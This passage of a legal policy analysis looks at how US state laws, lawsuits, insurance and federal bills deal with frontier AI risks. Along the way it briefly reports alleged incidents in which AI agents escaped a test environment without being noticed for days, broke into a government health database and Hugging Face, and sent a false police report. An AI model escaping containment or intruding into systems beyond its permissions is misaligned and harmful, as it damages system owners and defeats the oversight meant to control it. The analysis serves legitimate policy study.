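The states want fines, data deletion, and court orders that could stop advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts certain safeguards. No court appears to have ruled on these claims. By suing separately, the attorneys general can put their cases before local juries, but eight juries could disagree about how safe ChatGPT has to be, leaving standards that vary by state, as separate state statutes do.

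An earlier case from Florida is slightly further along. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28 the attorney general asked the state court to bar OpenAI from developing models without "third-party guardrails", as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the request. He argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. If it agreed, a Florida judge would have a power over model development that none of the three state frontier laws gives to anyone.

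### The suit to halt new models

Four nonprofit groups made the most ambitious request on November 12, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court under the Unfair Competition Law. According to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026), the groups claim that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems.

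Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on recent incidents. The plaintiffs allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and that the company took days to notice. They also cite incidents in which agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. They quote the companies' executives as well, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

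The groups want a court order rather than money, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would bar developing or deploying more capable systems, and would also bar letting AI systems run research into such systems on their own. The case is less than a month old, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any substantive issue. Before the groups sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had reported that lawyers were doubtful about suits to prevent an AI disaster.

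### Suing before a catastrophe

A person who only fears a blackout usually cannot sue over it. To have standing (the right to bring a case) in federal court, a plaintiff needs an injury that has happened or is imminent. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by a plaintiff who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The court held that speculative fear of future harm was not an injury. The AI plaintiffs have much better evidence, since the companies themselves call the danger serious and their models have already broken into real systems. But those break-ins injured the systems' owners, and few of the people who might die in a blackout could show any loss so far.

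Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the US Supreme Court took a stricter view in 2024, so the groups probably have a better chance in state court than in federal court. Consumer protection statutes let attorneys general sue without having suffered any loss.

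A plaintiff with standing still has to persuade a judge to act before a disaster happens. California courts want evidence of a realistic threat before they issue an order, and they can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to settle complex policy questions. The companies will probably argue that the legislature considered these dangers when it wrote SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban on releases. The groups can reply that SB 53 never gave anyone permission to release a dangerous model.

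The order would also be hard to write. A judge with no technical staff would have to define "more capable" and then supervise research at five companies. Developers outside the case could continue their work. A narrower order, such as one requiring the companies to isolate test environments properly, seems more realistic, because the July escape shows both the danger and the remedy. But it would do little to stop a person who buys access to a released model from using it to attack the grid.

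### Proving cause and collecting damages

If the grid attack did happen, families would have to connect the deaths to a particular model. The attacker might have used several models or run a downloaded copy that left no records with the developer. The utility might have ignored a known flaw in its software. The developer could argue that another model would have helped just as much, as Anthropic did when it defended Fable 5 in June. It would also say that the attacker alone was responsible because he or she committed a crime. Courts sometimes accept this defense, though it is weaker if the defendant should have foreseen the crime.

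Courts can also limit liability for policy reasons. New York's highest court held in 1985 that the utility Con Edison did not have to compensate a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout, even though it had been grossly negligent. The landlord bought the electricity for those stairs, and the judges worried about liability to millions of people. An AI developer would have even less connection to most victims of a blackout than Con Edison had to the tenant.

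Even a developer that loses in court can pay only what it has. The model in the earlier example had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion blackout, so the expected loss to the public was $100 million a year.

If the developer has only $20 billion to lose, its own expected cost is much smaller:

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million a year

A developer that considered only its own liability would not spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the benefit to the public would far exceed that cost. Google could pay far more in damages than a startup could, so fear of damages is weakest among the small developers that the frontier laws also miss. This weakens one of the main arguments for relying on general law.

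### Published safety frameworks as evidence

A narrow disclosure law can make these general laws more effective. SB 53 requires developers to describe their practices in a framework, which officials can compare with what the companies did. Suppose a framework says that the company tests every new model in a sealed environment, but staff connect one to the internet. California's attorney general could sue under SB 53, and Arizona's could challenge the same statement as deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, even though Arizona has no frontier law.

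Frameworks could help injured people too. A company that has listed cyberattacks on infrastructure among its risks will have trouble claiming that nobody could have foreseen one. If its competitors all describe a safeguard it lacks, a jury may conclude that the safeguard was reasonable. Courts often let juries consider a company's own policy, though they do not usually treat it as the legal standard of care.

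But deception claims generally require a statement that matters to customers' decisions, and few ChatGPT users read a safety framework before subscribing. The victims of a blackout may never have used the model. The threat of such claims also gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, as SB 53's penalties already do. If New York's new office enforces the state's requirement to describe practices "in detail", it could therefore help consumer protection officials in other states.

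### Insurers and the fear of damages

Supporters of liability can answer that lawsuits can help prevent disasters even if they are filed only afterward. Companies change their behavior when they expect to pay damages, and insurers can demand precautions in return for coverage. An insurer might charge more to a developer that had no outside security review, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers.

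There is some evidence that legal pressure is already affecting AI companies. Anthropic has told investors that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. In August, two months after Florida sued, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, though new state chatbot laws may also have influenced that decision. The potential sums are large enough for companies to take seriously. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

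Liability handles harm to children fairly well. There are many victims, chat logs can show what happened, and companies and insurers can use each case to help estimate the cost of the next. But insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Anthropic warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such a catastrophe.

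Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act and its later amendments require reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, in exchange for a limit on their liability. A similar arrangement could make liability a more useful deterrent for frontier AI, but courts could not create it without a new statute.

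## Which frontier risks the laws cover and which they miss

Lawsuits and insurance mostly deal with harm after it happens. Whether anyone has to prevent it depends on the combined coverage of state statutes, federal powers, general law and European rules, since one may cover a risk that another misses.

### Eight risks under six kinds of law

A law can deal with a risk in one of four ways:

- Duty: the developer must meet a standard that somebody else sets.
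- Disclosure only: the developer must publish or report something, and may have to keep its own promises, but it decides how safe to be.
- Discretion: an official or a court can act but does not have to, and the developer has no clear rule to follow beforehand.
- Nothing: no provision clearly deals with the risk.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and California's SB 53 is the only state frontier law in force. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's begins taking effect in stages that day, but neither will change any entry in the first column.

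| Risk | State frontier laws (California in force; New York and Illinois from 2027) | Single-use laws (in force) | Federal executive powers (in force) | General law (in force) | FRONTIER Act (pending) | EU AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Disclosure only | Nothing | Discretion | Discretion | Duty | Duty |
| Cyberattacks | Disclosure only if the model acts alone; probably nothing if a person directs it | Nothing | Discretion | Discretion | Duty | Duty |
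| Theft of model weights | Disclosure only | Nothing | Nothing | Discretion | Duty | Duty |
| Loss of control during internal use | Disclosure only | Nothing | Discretion, over foreign staff | Discretion | Duty | Duty, but disputed |
| Capable models under 10^26 operations | Nothing | Nothing | Discretion | Discretion | Nothing | Duty above 10^25, discretion below |
| Open-weight models from foreign developers | Disclosure only, above 10^26 | Nothing | Discretion | Discretion | Duty, above 10^26 | Duty, above 10^25 |
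| Serious harm below the catastrophic line | Nothing, apart from a few incident reports | Duty, for the harms each law names | Discretion | Duty | Disclosure only, for some incidents | Duty |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | Nothing | Nothing | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion |

American laws now in force impose a duty only for smaller-scale harms. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a suicide-prevention protocol, but no statute sets a standard for how well a developer must keep its model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

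Disclosure is most useful if companies already manage these risks well. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to threats such as bioterrorism. In another rating, the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. The index predates SB 53's duties, which may have improved companies' practices. But a company with weak practices can still comply with SB 53 by describing them accurately and following them.

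The entries for the FRONTIER Act are somewhat generous. They count as duties because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but only large developers would need these frameworks. The U.S. House text also covers a model's help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds nothing because other public models give the same help, much as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. Another clause supports the opposite reading, since it excludes only information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model". The department could probably settle the question by regulation.

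### Two invented developers

Suppose a company called Halden has $5 billion in annual revenue. Its largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and is unusually good at attacking industrial software. A second company, Brightwell, has $200 million in revenue and a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

Halden has ten times the revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin, but it is not a frontier developer because it has never trained a model above the compute threshold. It does not have to publish a framework or report an incident, and its safety staff do not get the act's whistleblower protection. New York and Illinois use the same threshold. If Halden had also trained a model above the threshold, it would need a framework only for that model.

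President Trump's June 2026 order comes closer to covering Halden because it selects models by their hacking ability, but Halden can decline to take part. The Commerce Department could send Halden a letter like the one Anthropic received, but officials would first have to find out what the model can do, which Halden doesn't have to tell them.

The FRONTIER Act's duties and emergency power apply only to frontier models, so they would not cover Halden's model. Yet the bill would stop states from requiring new reports on safety incidents involving "an AI model", whatever its size. A state could not require reports of break-ins by Halden's model, and no federal official would receive them either.

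The bill's effect on state disclosure and audit rules for such models is less clear. The parts of the preemption clause that cover those rules use the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models. A state could therefore argue that it can still require a safety framework from Halden. The Commerce Department would also keep whatever export-control power it has over Halden's model, because the bill's limits on other federal action apply only to frontier models.

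Only the EU act puts a firm duty on Halden before any harm occurs. Halden's model is at four times the European threshold, so the company must test it, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft. These duties don't apply if Halden sells the model only in the United States.

Brightwell is a frontier developer under the state laws but is too small for their main duties. In California it must publish a basic description of its model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The act's $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers, according to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), so the act sets no fine even if Brightwell lies about its model's dangers. California's attorney general could probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but the usual maximum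 penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Brightwell would need a framework only if it had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Its training run alone would probably not take it that far. Assume that a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. One dollar then buys:

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 ÷ 2 = 7.2 × 10^17 operations

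The training run would therefore cost:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (7.2 × 10^17) ≈ $280 million

Other development, security and evaluation costs also count, so Brightwell could be above or below the threshold. Either way, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its model in an emergency, and failing to report an incident could cost it up to $1 million a day. The EU act has no revenue test for its model duties, so all of them would apply to Brightwell if it sold the model in the EU.

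The state laws impose their full duties only on developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Halden doesn't meet the compute test, and Brightwell doesn't meet the revenue test. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which is still pending, would probably cover both developers. According to CSIS, the bill applies to models that cost more than $5 million in computing if the developer spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous year. Halden's model cost about $56 million at the prices assumed above, and a company of its size could easily meet the yearly spending test.

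### Foreign open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

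A ban in sensitive infrastructure could protect a power company from hidden flaws in a model it runs. But it would do little to prevent the attack on the power grid, because the attacker could download the same model, remove its safeguards and run it on rented computers.

The state frontier laws do not exempt foreign developers. SB 53 applies to any "person" who has trained a frontier model and does not specify where. The New York State Senate text covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which would include a Chinese frontier model running on a server in Albany. But the duties fall on the developer in China, and the American company running the model has none unless it is also a frontier developer. One of New York's penalties refers to "any person" who operates a model without a current disclosure statement, but only large frontier developers have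 to file one.

The compute threshold may exclude most of these Chinese models. According to CSIS, the three models that Epoch AI counted above 10^26 in May 2026 were all American (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Even if a Chinese model qualified, a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

Federal officials have a broader power over foreign technology. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can ban transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it banned sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban on an AI model would affect companies such as Airbnb much more than criminals. Opponents could also argue that freely published weights are "informational materials", as a plaintiff argued about Anthropic's models in June.

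The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts "in concert or participation" with it. An American cloud company that offered a Chinese model under a contract with its developer might be covered, but one that had simply downloaded the weights probably would not be. The EU requires a foreign provider of a model with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU. This gives regulators someone to contact, but they still cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

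### Four causes of the gaps

Foreign open-weight models are a problem partly because of a gap between statutes. Frontier laws bind developers that American officials may be unable to reach. Single-use laws bind American companies that use the models, but these laws do not address hacking. A law could narrow the gap by putting duties on companies that host powerful models or, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have, on those that rent out computing power.

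The AI statutes also miss Halden's model and attacks that cause serious but limited harm. If a model shuts down a hospital's computers and ten patients die, the deaths are too few to meet the frontier laws' definition of catastrophic risk, and no chatbot or deepfake law applies. The families can sue afterward, but general law is the developer's only legal reason to prevent the attack.

Legislators copied other gaps from one statute to the next. For example, the laws probably don't cover cyberattacks led by a person, and they require companies to report stolen model weights only if somebody is hurt. The Illinois General Assembly kept both gaps even though Mythos had alarmed the White House in April 2026, before the bill reached the governor.

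SB 53 has a broader definition of theft in its whistleblower chapter, where a theft of model weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". Property can be intangible, so a stolen model might qualify even if nobody is hurt. However, this definition only helps decide which employees the chapter protects, not what a company must report. New York and Illinois copied the narrower version.

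The FRONTIER Act uses much of the states' wording but fills some of its gaps by covering cyber weapons and thefts that hurt nobody.

Some protections, such as the Illinois audit, are missing only because they have not started yet. They will start unless Congress or a court removes the law first. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in 2027, for example, the Illinois audit would probably never begin.

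The bill's safety assessments have no fixed starting date. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor within a year after the Commerce Department first licenses one with room for new clients. The department must write the licensing rules within 180 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the first license, so an administration that disliked the assessments could delay them for years. Comprehensive laws can also take effect slowly. The EU act gave developers until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

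The remaining cause is a lack of authority to act. CSIS notes that nobody could have compelled Anthropic to hold back Mythos in April. The company's decision to do so was consistent with a voluntary pledge that leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but another company might have released the model. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's later models in June, it relied on a law written for exports. Legislators in both California and New York passed bills with stronger limits on dangerous releases, but governors rejected the bills or had the limits removed. This gap therefore results more from politics than from the habit of writing narrow laws.

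### The case for narrow laws

Charles Lindblom defended this method in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), arguing that officials cannot foresee all the effects of a large reform, so they do better to make small changes and correct mistakes as they appear. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this works only if existing policy is mostly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the means of dealing with it changes too much between steps. Frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. Companies had been subject to SB 53 for about half a year when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an event the act's drafters had not planned for.

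Still, a small change is often the only one that can pass. After the broad Great American AI Act met opposition from many sides, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists four other sponsors, for a total of three from each party. Narrowing the bill attracted sponsors, but the bill has not yet received a vote.

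Supporters of the patchwork also value experimentation. Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that AI is too large and changes too fast for one legislature to manage. He writes that "independent bodies produce independent ideas". He wants Congress to set a federal floor for the risks it is best placed to handle, including threats to human survival, and to let states go further. He considers the cost of following several state laws negligible for the largest AI companies, but offers no figures.

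The frontier laws are weak evidence for the claim about independent ideas, because the people who wrote them did not work independently. CSIS found that many of the same people and companies influenced the rules in several places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead work on Europe's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the European code and the report behind SB 53. State legislators also coordinated their bills, and the same few developers lobbied nearly everywhere.

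States have experimented more with ways of checking developers. Illinois requires an audit, New York has an office that can write rules, and Michigan's bill would use a spending test. If all three survive, legislators could see whether auditors find more than officials do, or whether a spending test covers the right companies. But catastrophes are rare, so a state could go years without one even under a bad law. Legislators would have to compare failed tests, thefts and near misses instead, which current reporting rules mostly leave out.

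The third advantage is that narrow laws are easier to correct. Sebastien Laye, writing in the Washington Examiner, prefers laws with precise remedies and expiry dates to broad ones, and names the theft of model weights as a subject that could have its own law. A separate state law on theft is a good idea. It could require developers to report any theft within 72 hours, might fit on one page, and would fix one of the copied gaps without reopening the rest of SB 53. An expiry date would be riskier, because opponents could end the reporting duty by blocking the law's renewal.

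Legislators have less to get wrong when a law covers a narrow subject, but they still have to define that subject carefully. Laye criticizes Nevada's and Illinois's restrictions on AI therapy as so broad that they may discourage harmless tools, such as those that direct people to crisis services.

### Whether states have the capacity

A weak regulator can undermine even a well-written law. Bullock doubts that Illinois can design and run a technical auditing program for companies based in other states, and he considers the federal government much better equipped to do so, even at its least effective. He also thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep New York's office from regulating California companies as strictly as the Commerce Department could.

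His comparison is fair if Congress pays for the work, but the FRONTIER Act authorizes no money for most of it. New York can charge large developers for its office's costs, and a well-funded state office could do a better job than a federal one with no budget.

Federal and state governments could also share enforcement. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports from the Commerce Department. After notifying federal officials, they could usually sue developers for the same penalties the federal government can seek, unless it had already brought its own case. A state could then enforce technical rules without having to write them. This arrangement does not depend on preemption, so Congress could keep it in a law that left stricter state rules in force.

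### Whether narrow laws lead to broader ones

A modest law may also reduce the pressure for a stronger one, because legislators can say they have dealt with the problem. The best evidence comes from New York, which replaced its strict bill with a text close to SB 53 after California enacted that lighter law. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect" on later bills.

New York might have weakened its bill even without SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when no state had a lighter frontier law to copy, so governors did not need SB 53 as a reason to reject strict rules. SB 53 may have had more influence on which weaker text New York adopted than on whether it weakened the bill at all.

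Other evidence suggests that narrow laws can prepare the way for stronger ones. Bullock notes that parts of the Great American AI Act came almost word for word from SB 53. Requirements for outside audits failed in California and New York in 2025 but passed in Illinois a year later, and the federal proposals added licensed assessors. CSIS says Virginia and Connecticut had already enacted this licensing model, which seems too strong for Virginia, since Future of Privacy Forum found that the state's law only orders a study. Still, state legislators had been discussing licensing before it became a central part of a federal bill.

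California and New York also let officials accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict. Congress could therefore take over incident reporting without preempting either state's law.

The timing suggests that events mattered more than the number of laws already passed. Trahan said she came to support a federal bill because of Mythos, and California's proposals for testing and emergency shutdowns followed the break-ins of 2026. The existing laws gave legislators a text they could strengthen quickly. Most of the stronger rules are still only proposals, and the main one to become law is the Illinois audit requirement. Three laws in little more than a year are too few to settle whether events or earlier laws mattered more.

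Privacy law has a longer and less encouraging record. Narrow privacy laws have spread from state to state much more easily than they have led to a broad federal one. Every other state eventually adopted a data breach rule like California's, but Congress still has not passed a general privacy law.

A broad law can also reduce the pressure for further action. Bullock worried that preemption in the June draft could keep the rules of 2026 in place indefinitely, because state laws are so much easier to pass than federal ones. The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but has no end date. California can amend SB 53 in any legislative session, but under permanent federal preemption it would have to wait for Congress to improve the rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports.
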